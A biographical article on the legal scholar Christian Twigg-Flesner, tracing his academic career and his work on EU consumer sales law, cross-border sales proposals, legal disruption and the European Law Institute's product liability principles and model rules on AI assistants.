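# Christian Twigg-Flesner: career and work on consumer law, product liability and AI

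## Education and academic posts, from Sheffield to Warwick

Christian Twigg-Flesner is a legal scholar at the University of Warwick in England. He works on contract, consumer and commercial law, and since about 2016 much of his research has examined how digital technology affects those fields. The European Law Institute (ELI), a non-profit body that drafts proposals for improving European law, published his two main contributions on artificial intelligence. The first is a 2021 set of principles for reforming the EU's rules on defective products. The second, written with three colleagues, is a 2025 set of model rules for AI assistants that make contracts on a consumer's behalf.

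Most consumer law rules presuppose a person who looks at the offers, could at least read the terms, and then decides, usually knowing less than the trader does. An application that picks and orders the weekly groceries takes that person out of the decision. Twigg-Flesner asked a seminar in November 2023 whether this would create new problems for contract law, according to the abstract in the University of Reading's *CCLFR Research Seminar with Professor Christian Twigg-Flesner*. In *Digital Assistants and Consumer Law*, Twigg-Flesner (2025) went further, asking whether lawyers should re-examine the assumption that consumers are at an informational disadvantage. In *Adapting Consumer Law to New Technologies*, he and Geraint Howells, a frequent co-author, argue for a methodical approach in which different technologies may call for different legal responses (Twigg-Flesner and Howells, 2024).

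Twigg-Flesner was interested in technology before the current wave of language models. In a September 2020 post, *Legal Disruption and Times of Crisis*, he wrote that he had been intrigued for some time by the work of Clayton Christensen, the business scholar known for the idea of disruptive technology.

### Consumer law and EU directives

Ordinary contract law mostly holds people to the bargains they make. Consumer law gives extra protection to people who buy from businesses for private purposes. It requires traders to give certain information before a sale and lets buyers cancel many online and doorstep purchases. It also provides remedies for faulty goods, invalidates unfair contract terms and bans misleading or aggressive selling. Product liability, a related field, makes producers pay for the harm that defective products cause.

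Much of this law in Europe began as EU directives. A directive sets a result that every member state must achieve by a deadline, and each state then writes its own legislation to achieve it, which lawyers call transposition. An EU regulation applies directly, so it needs no transposition. Some directives set only a minimum level of protection, and states may keep or add stricter rules. This is called minimum harmonisation. Other directives set a level that states may neither exceed nor fall below. The EU consumer legislation in force is collectively called the consumer acquis, from the French for "what has been acquired".

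Twigg-Flesner (2022), in *Who knows what the future holds*, described how the United Kingdom transposed EU directives. Ministers mostly used a power in the European Communities Act 1972 to make regulations without a full Act of Parliament. These regulations usually became law once the Secretary of State signed them, unless either House voted to annul them. The drafters often copied the directive almost word for word, and government policy was to avoid "gold-plating", or going beyond what the directive required. English contract law has no code, and judges developed most of it case by case. The new regulations therefore applied alongside the judge-made law without changing it, and over the years consumer contracts came under a largely separate statutory regime.

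The method worked less well where Britain already had a statute on the same subject. A 1999 directive on consumer sales required goods to meet the standards set by the contract and the law, and entitled buyers to repair or replacement if they did not. Britain's Sale of Goods Act 1979 already let a buyer reject faulty goods and end the contract. The government kept that right and added the new remedies to it. The result was so complicated that a government review in 2006 singled it out as a bad example of implementing EU law. Twigg-Flesner, then at the University of Hull, complained to the Guardian of "a bizarre mismatch of remedies", as quoted in ExpertFile's *Prof. Christian Twigg-Flesner*. Parliament replaced the scheme in the Consumer Rights Act 2015, after proposals from the Law Commission, which recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales.

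Britain left the EU in 2020 but kept most EU law. As Twigg-Flesner explained, the European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018 copied it into domestic law as it stood at the moment of withdrawal. The UK had stopped transposing newer directives even before withdrawal was complete, and it took no action on the two 2019 directives on consumer sales and digital content. British consumer lawyers therefore now work with two bodies of law that share an origin and are slowly diverging.

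### Sheffield, Nottingham Trent and Hull

Twigg-Flesner studied law at the University of Sheffield, where he received his LLB in 1997 and his PhD in 2002. According to his University of Warwick staff profile, he began his full-time academic career at Nottingham Trent University in 1999. He returned to Sheffield in 2002 as a lecturer and stayed for two years.

In 2004 he joined the University of Hull, again as a lecturer. He was promoted to Senior Lecturer and then Reader (in Britain, traditionally the grade just below professor), and became Professor of Commercial Law in September 2010, according to an author note from that period in LoveReading's *Books By Christian (Professor of Commercial Law, University of Hull) Twigg-Flesner*. He held the chair until he left in 2017, and was head of the law school from 2012 to 2014. While at Hull he also advised House of Lords select committee inquiries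 and the Law Commission, and explained shoppers' rights to the press. BBC News, for instance, quoted him on retailers who send customers with faulty goods to the manufacturer.

Twigg-Flesner was still at Hull in November 2015, according to the University of Oxford's *Professor Tarun Khaitan appointed Academic Fellow of the Honourable Society* (2015), which fits the dates Warwick gives. The University of Rijeka's *Christian Twigg-Flesner*, a profile from a Croatian law faculty, lists the Hull post as 2004 to 2010, but the end date is a mistake, as 2010 is the year he got the chair.

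### Warwick

He moved to Warwick Law School in September 2017. He signed the September 2020 post as Professor of International Commercial Law, and the same title appears in the publisher's biography for his 2021 textbook *Foundations of International Commercial Law* and in the first footnote of his 2022 paper on the acquis. By the Reading seminar of November 2023 he was Professor of Contract and Consumer Law, so his title probably changed in 2022 or 2023. The University of Reading mistakenly dated the newer title to September 2017, when he joined Warwick.

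The newer name fits his recent work better, since international commercial law deals with cross-border business between firms, such as sales, finance and arbitration, while his AI projects concern consumers. But the name is weak evidence that his interests have shifted. He was writing on consumer law long before he came to Warwick, and he has not dropped the commercial side. The University of Warwick still lists international and transnational commercial law among his interests, along with the automation of transactions through algorithms and AI, 3D printing, online platforms and data transactions.

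He is also Deputy Head of School, according to his 2026 staff profile. He already held the post in November 2023, when he was also Director of Teaching and Learning.

### Fellowships, a research group and a journal

From 2011 to 2014 Twigg-Flesner was an Academic Fellow of the Inner Temple, one of the four London societies, called Inns of Court, to which barristers in England and Wales belong. The scheme was for early and mid-career academics. According to the University of Exeter's *Christine Bicknell appointed Academic Fellow to the Inner Temple*, fellows served for three years and helped with education and training at the Inn, which in return supported their research with money, library access and introductions. The Inn appointed 40 academics over ten years, ending with the 2019 group, according to the Inner Temple's *Academic Fellows*. After the fellowship, Twigg-Flesner stayed connected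 to the Inn as an Associate Academic Fellow.

He was a Senior International Fellow at the University of Bayreuth in Germany from 2016 to 2018. The University of Rijeka also lists visiting professorships at Münster, Bielefeld and Osnabrück, all in Germany, and at City University of Hong Kong. The German posts are useful for someone who works on directives, because the same directive can have very different effects in a country with a civil code and in one without.

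Twigg-Flesner had earlier worked with the Acquis Group, formally the European Research Group on Existing EC Private Law, whose scholars tried to derive coherent principles from the EC's scattered private-law rules. He was one of seven drafters of the group's response to a planned directive on consumer rights. The response, *Position Paper on the Proposal for a Directive on Consumer Rights* (Dannemann, Rochfeld and colleagues, 2009), discussed the fragmentation and inconsistency of the existing law. Two of the other drafters, Hans Schulte-Nölke and Fryderyk Zoll, later sat on the ELI's Executive Committee.

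His longest-running outside role is probably at the *Journal of Consumer Policy*, which has appeared since the 1970s and publishes economists and psychologists as well as lawyers. He was already one of its four editors when *Note from the Editors* (Mathios, Reisch and colleagues, 2008) appeared, and he is now its managing editor and law editor. He and four others signed an editorial on the new 2026–2030 board in the March 2026 issue, according to RePEc, an index of economics research. One of them, Vanessa Mak, had been on the project team for the ELI's model rules on AI assistants. He also edits a book series on commercial law for the publisher Edward Elgar and belongs to the Innovation and Technology Law Laboratory, a research network.

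### The European Law Institute

His role at the European Law Institute (ELI) matters most for his work on AI. Lawyers from across Europe founded the ELI in June 2011 on the model of the American Law Institute, which has drafted influential statements of American law since 1923. It is an association under Belgian law with its secretariat at the University of Vienna. According to the institute's *About ELI*, it has about 1,800 individual members from 64 jurisdictions, among them judges, academics and practising lawyers, and about 180 institutional members, including the European Parliament and the EU's Court of Justice. It is not an EU body, so British lawyers could continue to take part after 2020 as before.

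Twigg-Flesner is a Fellow, or voting member, of the European Law Institute (ELI). The ELI's *Articles of Association* (2025) require individual Fellows to speak and vote on their own convictions, without regard to the interests of particular stakeholders. The Fellows elected him to the Council at the annual conference in Vienna in September 2019, and the ELI's *Newsletter September* (2019) lists him among the 28 new members. The Council has up to 56 elected members, who serve unpaid for four years and may serve a second term. It elects the president and the executive, approves the budget, and decides which projects the institute takes on and whether the results are good enough. Teresa Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell, now the ELI's president, joined the Council in the same vote and later wrote the model rules on AI assistants with him.

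His term ended in 2023, after the Council adopted the AI assistants project in 2022 but before the final text came up for approval.

An ELI text goes through a good deal of drafting before it carries the institute's name. The European Law Institute's *ELI Project Guidelines* (2024) set out the steps:

1. The would-be authors, whom the ELI calls Reporters, submit a proposal and a feasibility study with a sample of the rules they have in mind. The Council accepts the project, sends it back or turns it down.
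2. The Reporters write successive drafts. An advisory committee of experts comments on them, as does a second committee open to any individual member, and two or three Council members act as assessors of quality.
3. A meeting goes through the full draft provision by provision. The Reporters revise it, the Council comments on the revised version, and they revise again.
4. The Council votes on the final draft. It can approve it, ask for changes or reject it.
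5. The Fellows vote, with at least three weeks to do so. They can only accept or refuse the text as a whole.

The AI assistants project followed the regular procedure, not the faster one that leaves out the last vote. Twigg-Flesner was, in his words, the "person-with-the-file" among the Reporters; the Edinburgh Centre for Commercial Law's *Digital Assistants, Consumers and Technological Governance* describes him as "lead co-reporter". Officials from the European Commission and representatives of the consumer organisation BEUC and the retail federation EuroCommerce observed the work and could see the drafts. The Fellows adopted the model rules on 15 April 2025.

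A text adopted by the European Law Institute (ELI) has no legal force. No court has to apply it and no trader has to obey it until a legislature turns it into law. The guidelines describe the institute's concern as the law "not as it is, but as it should be". Adoption doesn't mean that all 1,800 members supported a text, since it takes only a simple majority of the votes cast, and members who don't vote are counted as abstaining. But an ELI text has been scrutinised, and its form is close to that of legislation, which makes it easy for officials to borrow from. In the institute's *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025), Twigg-Flesner said he hoped that legislators around the world would draw on the model rules when they updated their consumer laws.

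## Work on consumer sales and European contract law from 2000

Twigg-Flesner's early research was about what the law does for people who buy faulty goods. In a German case that reached the EU's Court of Justice, for example, a Ms Putz bought a dishwasher online from Medianess Electronics and found after it was installed that it was faulty. She asked the firm to remove and replace it, but the firm did not respond, according to Mondaq's *Joined cases C65-09 and C87-09 Weber v Wittmer*.

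### Faulty goods and the 1999 directive

Her claim rested on the 1999 Consumer Sales Directive, which obliged sellers to deliver goods in conformity with the contract. A dishwasher conformed if it matched the seller's description, did what dishwashers normally do, and had the quality and performance a buyer could reasonably expect. If the buyer had mentioned a special purpose and the seller had accepted it, the dishwasher also had to be fit for that purpose. The fault had to exist at delivery, but the law presumed that it did if it appeared within six months.

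The buyer's remedies came in two stages. She could first ask for a free repair or replacement, unless this was impossible or put a disproportionate cost on the seller. If that failed, took too long or caused her significant inconvenience, she could keep the machine at a reduced price or, unless the fault was minor, end the contract and get her money back. In Ms Putz's case, the court ruled in 2011 that a seller who replaces a faulty machine must also remove the old one and install the new one, or pay for the work, even if the contract did not include installation.

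A seller must supply goods that conform to the contract, while a manufacturer chooses whether to give a guarantee, how long it lasts and what it covers. If a pump leaks in the third month, the shop has to put it right even if the manufacturer gave no guarantee. If the motor fails in the fourth year of a five-year motor guarantee, the buyer's claim is against the manufacturer, and the directive's two-year period for claims against the seller has run out. The names don't help shoppers tell the two obligations apart. In *Consumer Protection in the European Union*, Zollers, Hurd and Shears called the seller's duty a "legal guarantee", one of two categories of guarantee in the directive.

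Some shops took advantage of the confusion. "The retailer likes shepherding you off to the manufacturer," Twigg-Flesner told BBC News, as quoted by ExpertFile. He said extended warranties were not always good value but could still be worth having for extras such as a loan machine or technical support.

The directive had a long and difficult passage. The Commission published a Green Paper, or discussion document, in 1993, and many people thought the draft directive that followed three years later was much weaker. Consumer organisations still welcomed the final directive. The European Consumer Centre called it a milestone in its newsletter, according to The Irish Times' *Longer guarantees for EU consumers under directive*.

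In a 2000 article subtitled "all talk and no do?", Twigg-Flesner and the commercial lawyer Robert Bradgate agreed that the directive was the EU's biggest step so far in harmonising substantive consumer contract law. But they called it "weak and riddled with conceptual difficulties" and hard to reconcile with English sales law. In a 2002 article, they discussed "network liability", under which the businesses that cooperate in selling a branded product could share responsibility for its quality.

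### The mismatch in British law

They were right that the directive was difficult to fit into English law. Under the older British rules, a buyer could reject a faulty dishwasher only until they had "accepted" it, for instance by keeping it for more than a reasonable time, and nobody could say exactly how long that was. The directive's remedies lasted much longer, but the buyer normally had to give the seller a chance to repair or replace the machine first. From 2003, British buyers had to work out which set of rights still applied.

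In the article "Are you entitled to a refund when the item you've bought is faulty?", Twigg-Flesner complained to the Guardian about this mismatch and called finding the right remedy "a minefield". The paper described him as a professor, so he probably said this after September 2010, by which time the two schemes had been in force together for more than seven years.

In 2010 he also had a chance to propose a solution, when the government's business department commissioned a report from a team he led with Geraint Howells. *Consolidation and Simplification of UK Consumer Law* (Howells and Twigg-Flesner, 2010) found that the problems went beyond the directive. Three statutes set almost identical quality standards for goods, and the type of contract determined which one applied. The courts had treated made-to-order dentures as a sale of goods, but a commissioned portrait as a contract for work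 and materials. Two people could pay the same monthly sum for the same car, one under a conditional sale and the other under hire purchase. Different Acts governed their contracts, and only the person with the conditional sale had the directive's remedies.

The report recommended one consumer statute with a single quality standard and, as far as possible, a single set of remedies. Howells and Twigg-Flesner accepted that some consumers would lose out but thought the gain in clarity was worth it. Hirers, for example, did not lose the right to reject goods by accepting them, as buyers did, and the proposed rules would have put them under the stricter regime. For services, Howells and Twigg-Flesner wanted a tougher rule, under which a plumber who had taken reasonable care would still be liable if the work did not achieve the result the customer could reasonably expect.

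Parliament followed much of the 2010 report's advice on goods. The *Consumer Rights Act 2015 Explanatory Notes* (2015) name the report, together with the Law Commissions' work, as a source of the reform. The Act brought the rules on goods into one place. It gives buyers a short-term right to reject goods, normally for 30 days, then a right to repair or replacement, and after that a price reduction or a final right to reject. Hull's account of the research for the REF, the UK's national assessment of university research, states that the government accepted the report's findings. Universities write these accounts to show their influence, and this claim is too broad because Parliament kept the old test of reasonable care and skill for services.

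### Evidence to the House of Lords

Meanwhile, the European Commission was reviewing the whole consumer acquis, and it published a Green Paper in February 2007. In *No sense of purpose or direction?*, Twigg-Flesner argued that the Commission had clearly already decided some questions and was consulting on them only as a formality. He also argued that the Green Paper analysed many issues superficially and left out others that belonged in a thorough review. He found this "very worrying" in a project meant to make the law more coherent.

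He gave evidence to several House of Lords inquiries in these years. He sent a written submission to the inquiry that led to the House of Lords' *European contract law*, which took evidence in 2005. On 25 October 2007 he and Howells appeared in person to discuss a new directive on timeshares, according to UK Parliament's *Select Committee on European Union Minutes of Evidence* (2007). One question was how far general consumer law already dealt with bad selling practices. Twigg-Flesner pointed to the directive on unfair commercial practices, which treats it as misleading to leave out important information that a consumer needs for an informed decision. He told the committee that English law had not regulated such omissions so tightly before.

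The third inquiry concerned a more consequential proposal, the Consumer Rights Directive, which the Commission put forward in October 2008. It would have replaced four existing directives, including the one on consumer sales. Most of it required full harmonisation, so states could no longer give consumers more protection than the directive did. Britain would probably have had to abolish consumers' right to reject faulty goods. Twigg-Flesner had argued in print that the proposal would be bad for consumers, and according to the REF account, he based his evidence to the Lords on this work.

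The committee reached a similar view. In July 2009 it warned the government against agreeing to the proposal, according to UK Parliament's *Lords fear UK consumers may suffer under new EU proposals* (2009). It was concerned about the right to reject and criticised the two-year limit on the seller's liability, since people expect a boiler or a car to last longer. Baroness Howarth, who chaired the committee, wanted "differentiated" harmonisation that left states some flexibility, as quoted in UK Parliament's *Lords to debate EU Committee report on consumer rights directive* (2009). It is hard to tell how much Twigg-Flesner influenced the committee, because the right to reject was popular and the Law Commissions were defending it at the same time.

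Other governments also objected, and the directive that the EU adopted in 2011 left the 1999 rules on faulty goods almost unchanged. Twigg-Flesner concluded that the member states had little interest in full harmonisation of the main parts of consumer contract law. The EU would need another method if it wanted common rules for its single market.

### A regulation for cross-border sales only

In a short book, *A cross-border-only regulation for consumer transactions in the EU*, Twigg-Flesner (2012) proposed that the EU stop trying to align every country's consumer law and instead pass one regulation that would apply only to cross-border sales. He developed the idea in a 2015 article, *CESL, Cross-Border Transactions and Domestic Law*.

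Suppose Ms Putz had ordered her dishwasher from a Dutch shop that advertised in Germany. Under the EU's Rome I regulation, German consumer law would protect her, and the shop could not contract out of that law's mandatory rules. A shop that advertises throughout the EU therefore has to take account of the consumer law of every member state, 28 of them when Twigg-Flesner was writing. Under his proposal, the shop would need to know only two sets of rules, Dutch law for Dutch customers and a new EU regulation for customers elsewhere in the EU. Ms Putz would have the same rights against any foreign online seller in the EU. Whether these were better or worse than her rights under German law would depend on what the new regulation said.

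If she bought the machine from a shop in her own town, nothing would change. This is the main difference from harmonisation, which alters the law for every local purchase in every member state to help the few people who buy abroad. States would also keep some freedom to deal with local problems, within the limits of existing directives.

The plan needs a clear test of what counts as cross-border. Under the UN convention on international sales between businesses (CISG), the test is only whether the two parties have their places of business in different countries. Twigg-Flesner tried the same test for consumers, using their place of residence, and found it too broad. He thought a better test would be which law the two parties would expect to apply.

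| Situation | Test based on the parties' locations | Twigg-Flesner's test |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer and seller in the same country | Domestic | Domestic |
| Buyer orders online from a seller in another country | Cross-border | Cross-border |
| Buyer drives over a nearby border to shop in person | Cross-border | Domestic, unless the seller actively sought customers from the buyer's country |
| Buyer makes a purchase in person on holiday abroad | Cross-border | Domestic, with the same exception |
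| Seller travels to the buyer's country, for example to sell at a market | Cross-border | Domestic |

The exception is awkward because courts already have to decide when a trader "directs" its business at another country, which affects where a consumer can sue, and Twigg-Flesner thought their test was too easy to meet for his purposes. In one case an Austrian woman found a German car dealer through a search site and rang him about a car. It had gone, so he emailed her the details of another, and she travelled to Hamburg to buy it. The Austrian courts held that the dealer had directed his business at Austria, partly because his website gave the international dialling code. In another case, a man from Saarbrücken bought a used car just across the French border on his friends' recommendation, without having seen the dealer's website. The Court of Justice held that he could still rely on the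 special rules for consumers if the dealer had directed his business at Germany. Twigg-Flesner would have treated both purchases as domestic. He wanted proof that the trader had taken clear steps to attract foreign customers, and answering an enquiry was not enough.

### The Common European Sales Law

The Commission had a similar idea, and in October 2011 it proposed a Common European Sales Law (CESL), a complete set of sales rules for cross-border contracts. The proposal was the much reduced result of a large academic project to restate European private law, which some had hoped would lead to a European civil code. Twigg-Flesner approved of limiting it to cross-border sales but had doubts about almost everything else.

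Twigg-Flesner argued that the drafters of the CESL should have started from the problems people have when they buy from abroad, rather than from comparative law and the search for a coherent set of rules. One such problem is the pricing mistake, as when a website in Singapore offered laser printers worth about 3,800 Singapore dollars for 66. The CESL covered such mistakes, but readers had to combine several provisions to find the answer. Remedies were another problem, since repair or return may be reasonable when the shop is nearby but less so when the buyer has to send a dishwasher back across two borders. He suggested that a buyer might do better with a direct claim against the manufacturer, combined with the network liability that he and Bradgate had written about in 2002.

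He also objected that the CESL was optional. It would have applied only if both sides chose it, and the consumer would have had to receive a standard information notice and then agree to the CESL separately from the purchase. Twigg-Flesner thought consumers would have no real choice, because the trader would decide whether to offer the CESL and a consumer who wanted the goods would click through the extra screen. He wanted the rules to apply automatically.

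Restricting EU sales law to cross-border contracts had a mixed reception, and Twigg-Flesner responded to the main criticisms. One was that any dividing line leaves doubtful cases. He replied that most sales clearly fall on one side or the other, and that a website can ask customers where they live. Critics also worried that two parallel regimes would fragment the law. He answered that the cross-border rules should differ from domestic law only where the situation required it, and that two sets of rules are easier to handle than 28. This is a fair answer for sellers, but most consumers now deal only with their own country's rules, and he would have given them a second set. Tailoring the regulation to cross-border sales, which was his reason for having it, would also make the two sets differ more. He admitted that there was no empirical research on how consumers and traders would cope.

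In February 2014 the European Parliament voted to limit the proposed Common European Sales Law (CESL) to online and other distance sales. This brought it closer to Twigg-Flesner's version, but many governments still opposed it, and in December the Commission announced that it would withdraw the text. The EU returned to harmonisation instead, with two directives in 2019 on the sale of goods and on digital content. They apply to both domestic and cross-border contracts and mostly require full harmonisation, but they allow states to keep a short-term right to reject faulty goods, which the Lords had wanted to protect in 2009.

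### Books on EU consumer law and beyond

Twigg-Flesner's other books from this period are mostly broader surveys. He edited the *Cambridge Companion to European Union Private Law* (2010). *The Europeanisation of Contract Law* (second edition, 2013) introduces the debate over a common European contract law, traces how far EU legislation had changed English law, and weighs the arguments for and against going further. He edited the *Research Handbook on EU Consumer and Contract Law* (2016), and in his introduction he asks whether the field had come to a crossroads.

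By then he was questioning the purpose of the legislation as well as its method. The Commission often justified new consumer directives by saying that common rules would give people the confidence to shop abroad. Twigg-Flesner's *The Importance of Law and Harmonisation for the EU's Confident Consumer* argued that the EU had put too much emphasis on "law for law's sake" and too little on finding out which rules would have that effect. In May 2017 the Commission finished a review of the main consumer directives and decided that they needed better enforcement but no major reform. According to an abstract reproduced by ExpertFile, Twigg-Flesner was relieved, because the plans for the review had suggested something worse, but disappointed that the EU had missed a chance for a serious debate about what consumer law is for.

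His most substantial contribution to that debate is *Rethinking EU Consumer Law* (2018), written with Howells and the Finnish scholar Thomas Wilhelmsson. The three criticised the EU's artificial picture of the consumer and the drive towards full harmonisation, and examined the unexpected effects of EU rules on national law. They thought that EU consumer law could improve protection across Europe and even serve as a model elsewhere, but only if the EU changed its approach. Twigg-Flesner had expressed a similar hope in 2012, when he suggested that a successful cross-border regulation could become a template for other parts of the world.

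His textbook *Foundations of International Commercial Law* (2021) covers contracts between businesses, including the UN sales convention, which he had used as a starting point for his consumer proposal. With Hans Micklitz, a German specialist in European private law, he edited *The Transformation of Consumer Law and Policy in Europe* (2023), which includes chapters on consumer organisations and on protecting the interests of consumers whose identities are increasingly diffuse.

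## Digital technology, legal disruption and product liability from 2016

Much of Twigg-Flesner's early work on digital technology was still about faulty goods. At a workshop in Münster in October 2015, he asked whether sales law could deal with 3D-printed goods, and he published his answer as a chapter in Schulze and Staudenmayer's *Digital Revolution* (2016).

### 3D-printed goods

A 3D printer builds an object in thin layers from a digital design, called a CAD file. It can make spare parts that are no longer on sale. If a shopper needs a part for an old dishwasher, her rights depend on how she gets it. If she buys the finished part from a shop, she has the same rights as any other buyer. If she buys the design from a website and pays a printing firm to make the part, she has two contracts, and the one for the design is not an ordinary sale of goods. If she downloads a free design and prints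 it at home, she may have no contract. When the part breaks, she also has to find out whether the design, the printer or the plastic caused the failure.

EU law at the time required tangible goods to conform to the contract but had no such rule for digital files. Twigg-Flesner thought the 1999 directive might settle the printing firm's liability. It treated contracts to manufacture goods as sales but excused the seller if the fault came from materials the customer had supplied, such as cloth given to a tailor. Twigg-Flesner wanted the EU to make clear that the same applied to a customer's design. The firm would then be liable for bad printing but not for a bad design, though it might have to warn the customer of obvious flaws.

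On websites such as Etsy, buyers often can't tell whether the seller is a business, and so whether consumer law protects them. The American scholar Lucas Osborn had imagined a student who designs a widget for fun. She sells one copy in the first three months and 20,000 in the next three without doing any more work. Twigg-Flesner took this as a reason not to use the number of sales to decide whether someone is a business. He preferred to ask how regularly people offer designs, how many different ones they have, how sophisticated they are and what a buyer would reasonably expect. On this test the student might well remain a hobbyist, in which case her customers would have no consumer rights against her.

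He concluded that none of these problems was unique to 3D printing, since digital content and online platforms raised them too. In *Disruptive Technology*, a more general chapter that appeared in print in 2016, Twigg-Flesner (2017) warned against rushing to introduce new rules. He thought lawmakers should first establish exactly what problems a technology causes for businesses and consumers, or they might create more problems than they solved.

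Geraint Howells and Chris Willett replied to the 3D-printing chapter in the same volume. They suspected that sellers would be liable less often in this new market, and that tort law, which can compensate people who have no contract with the person responsible, might have to take over.

### Legal disruption

During the pandemic, Twigg-Flesner returned to the idea of disruption in *The potential of the Covid-19 Crisis to cause legal disruption to Contracts*, borrowing Clayton Christensen's distinction between sustaining and disruptive technology. Sustaining technology improves what established firms already sell. Disruptive technology starts in a separate market, often among customers those firms have neglected. It becomes disruptive when the established firms' own customers switch to it and the old market shrinks.

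Most legal change resembles sustaining technology. Lawyers apply the existing rules to something new, find a gap and fill it by analogy. For example, when the EU legislated for digital content in 2019, it copied the conformity requirement for goods. The legal theorist Roger Brownsword calls this approach "coherentism", and Twigg-Flesner does not consider it disruptive.

Sometimes lawmakers instead write rules for one problem that break with the existing pattern. Twigg-Flesner calls this level 1. The special rules exist beside the general law, like Christensen's separate market, and everything outside their scope stays the same. At level 2, which is the only level that is legal disruption in the full sense, the special rules begin to apply beyond their original target and erode the general law. A legislature may extend them openly, or judges may gradually adopt the principle behind them.

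When asked in June 2020 whether the pandemic had disrupted contract law, Twigg-Flesner answered "not yet". English contract law offers little help to a borrower who loses her job, because hardship alone does not excuse her from paying. In 2020 many countries let borrowers and tenants postpone payments, but this was at most a level 1 change, and the ordinary law would apply again once the measures expired. The change would reach level 2 if lawmakers kept a rule that excused late payment after a sudden loss of income, or if courts recognised such a principle in other cases. Iain Ramsay, a consumer credit scholar, had already suggested that a principle of "social force majeure" might be emerging.

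Twigg-Flesner did not think disruption was necessarily bad, since it can remove long-standing faults in the law. But he thought emergency rules should be temporary because people draft them in a hurry. Britain introduced its payment holidays by changing the financial regulator's guidance without amending the Consumer Credit Act, so lenders still had to send arrears notices after two missed instalments.

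In his September 2020 post, Twigg-Flesner used the concept to defend special rules for technology. He accepted that coherence matters but thought lawmakers should be free to depart from it if a targeted rule would deal better with a new development. His example was liability for digital technology, where rules that differed from ordinary product liability "might be better". The damage to coherence would be limited as long as the rules applied only to what they targeted.

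This is more convincing for a pandemic than for software. A payment holiday has an end date, while special rules for digital technology would cover more of the economy each year as more goods came to contain software. The concept helps to identify disruption but gives a legislator little help in predicting it.

### The Product Liability Directive of 1985

Under the Product Liability Directive (PLD) of 1985, producers were liable even if they had taken every care. Wagner (2024) quotes a recital in which liability without fault is the "sole means" of solving a problem "peculiar to our age of increasing technicality". But products in 1985 mostly stayed the same after they left the factory.

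Bernhard Koch, a professor of civil law at Innsbruck, showed why this matters in the European Law Institute's *Newsletter* (2021), with the example of a smartphone that catches fire and burns its owner's hand and sofa. The phone is a product because it is a movable thing. The owner can claim against its manufacturer, the maker of a defective component or the firm that imported it into the EU. If she can't identify a producer, she can claim against the supplier. If several are liable, she can recover the whole loss from any one of them.

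She has to prove her damage, a defect and a causal link. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect". That expectation depends on how the producer presented the product, what uses were reasonably foreseeable and when it came into circulation. She does not have to show which part failed or that anyone was careless. She can claim for the injury to her hand. She can also claim for the sofa because it was for private use, subject to a €500 threshold for property damage. The directive does not cover the phone itself, so she has to claim for that against the shop under sales law.

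The manufacturer escapes liability if it shows that the defect probably did not exist when it put the phone into circulation. This defence fails if the battery was faulty from the start. But if the manufacturer sent an update a year later that made the phone's built-in software dangerous, it could point out that the phone was safe when sold. If another company's app overworked the processor until the phone overheated, the owner would find it hard to prove that the phone was defective at all. She may also not know which of these things happened.

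It was also uncertain whether the app was a product. German law treats only physical things as movables. Austria's civil code defines things more broadly, but the Austrian legislature limited its product liability rules to physical things.

Koch thought courts could settle some of these disputes under existing law, but he wanted the directive to focus on when the producer last affected the product. Courts would presume that the defect was there from the start or came from a later update, unless the producer proved otherwise.

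### The ten Guiding Principles

Twigg-Flesner set out proposals for reform in *Guiding Principles for Updating the Product Liability Directive for the Digital Age*, the first of the European Law Institute's (ELI) innovation papers. According to the paper, publications in this series are usually no more than ten pages long and may be tentative. He consulted ELI members as he wrote, and the ELI Council approved the text on 21 January 2021. In the newsletter he said that "some adjustments to existing legislation are needed" to clarify how it applies to digital technology. He had been less cautious four months earlier, when he contemplated special rules. In Brownsword's terms, the paper was largely coherentist.

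*ELI Response to the Public Consultation on Civil Liability* (Koch, Borghetti and colleagues, 2022) restated and expanded on the principles. Twigg-Flesner was one of its seven authors.

The first three principles are general. Injured people should keep a simple route to compensation and be able to claim against several businesses. The law should balance their protection against innovation, because too little protection would damage trust in digital products and too much could discourage firms from making them. Product liability should also fit better with the law on product safety and consumer sales. The definitions in these areas differ, and the owner of the burnt phone has to claim against two different defendants.

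The fourth principle would extend the definition of a product to goods with digital elements, to digital content and to certain digital services. Koch supported the extension but thought Twigg-Flesner had been wrong to question whether the old directive already covered goods with digital elements. He thought it clearly did, because the Commission had said in 1988, when software came on physical media, that the directive covered software. The response they later wrote together is close to Koch's position, describing goods with digital elements as "commonly assumed" to be covered.

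Piotr Machnikowski, a law professor at Wrocław, agreed that producers should in principle remain strictly liable but questioned whether this should hold for intangible goods, according to the European Law Institute's *ELI Webinar on Guiding Principles for Updating the Product Liability Directive* (2021). He may have changed his mind, because he signed the 2022 response, which recommended covering software. One of its arguments was that it would be inconsistent to treat software as a product when it is part of a phone but not when someone downloads it separately.

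The next three principles update other definitions. The law should recognise the range of businesses that now help to supply a product. The test for a defect should take account of regular updates, since the producer's responsibility no longer ends at a single moment. Damage should perhaps include lost data and harm to other digital content. The 2022 response would also have dropped the restriction to property for private use, because people increasingly use the same things for work and leisure. It cited a chapter on 3D printing by Twigg-Flesner, Howells and Willett, and the hobbyist was again one of the examples.

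Twigg-Flesner's eighth principle concerns proof. In a smart home, a heating system may depend on a thermostat, an app and a sensor from three companies. If contracts link the companies, the injured person would need to prove only that the combination was defective. He took the idea of such a "commercial and technological unit" from a 2019 report by the Commission's expert group. If bad data from an outside source might have caused the accident, the producer would have to prove that it did.

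The ninth principle would adapt the defences, so that a manufacturer who supplies updates could not rely on the phone's condition on the day of sale. The tenth calls for a clear system of recourse, so that a business that has paid the victim can recover the money from whoever was responsible. If nobody can tell who that was, the businesses might share the cost.

Monique Goyens, the head of the European consumer organisation BEUC, welcomed the paper but argued in the same newsletter that victims should have to prove only that a product had caused their damage. She also wanted compensation for purely economic losses, which the 2022 response would have left to national law.

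### The new directive

The European Law Institute (ELI) followed the response with a complete draft directive, which its Council approved in July 2022. Twigg-Flesner had a smaller part in this work, and the *ELI Draft of a Revised Product Liability Directive* (2022) lists him as an ordinary member of the project team. Christiane Wendehorst wrote the first full version, and Koch and Jean-Sébastien Borghetti led the work as Reporters. But the draft credits Twigg-Flesner's Guiding Principles as one of its sources.

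The Commission published its own proposal on 28 September 2022. In *Product Liability Reform in the EU*, Karanikić Mirić wrote that the most significant changes in practice were its broader definitions of product, producer, defect and damage, and its easier rules of proof. Twigg-Flesner's fourth to eighth principles cover the same subjects.

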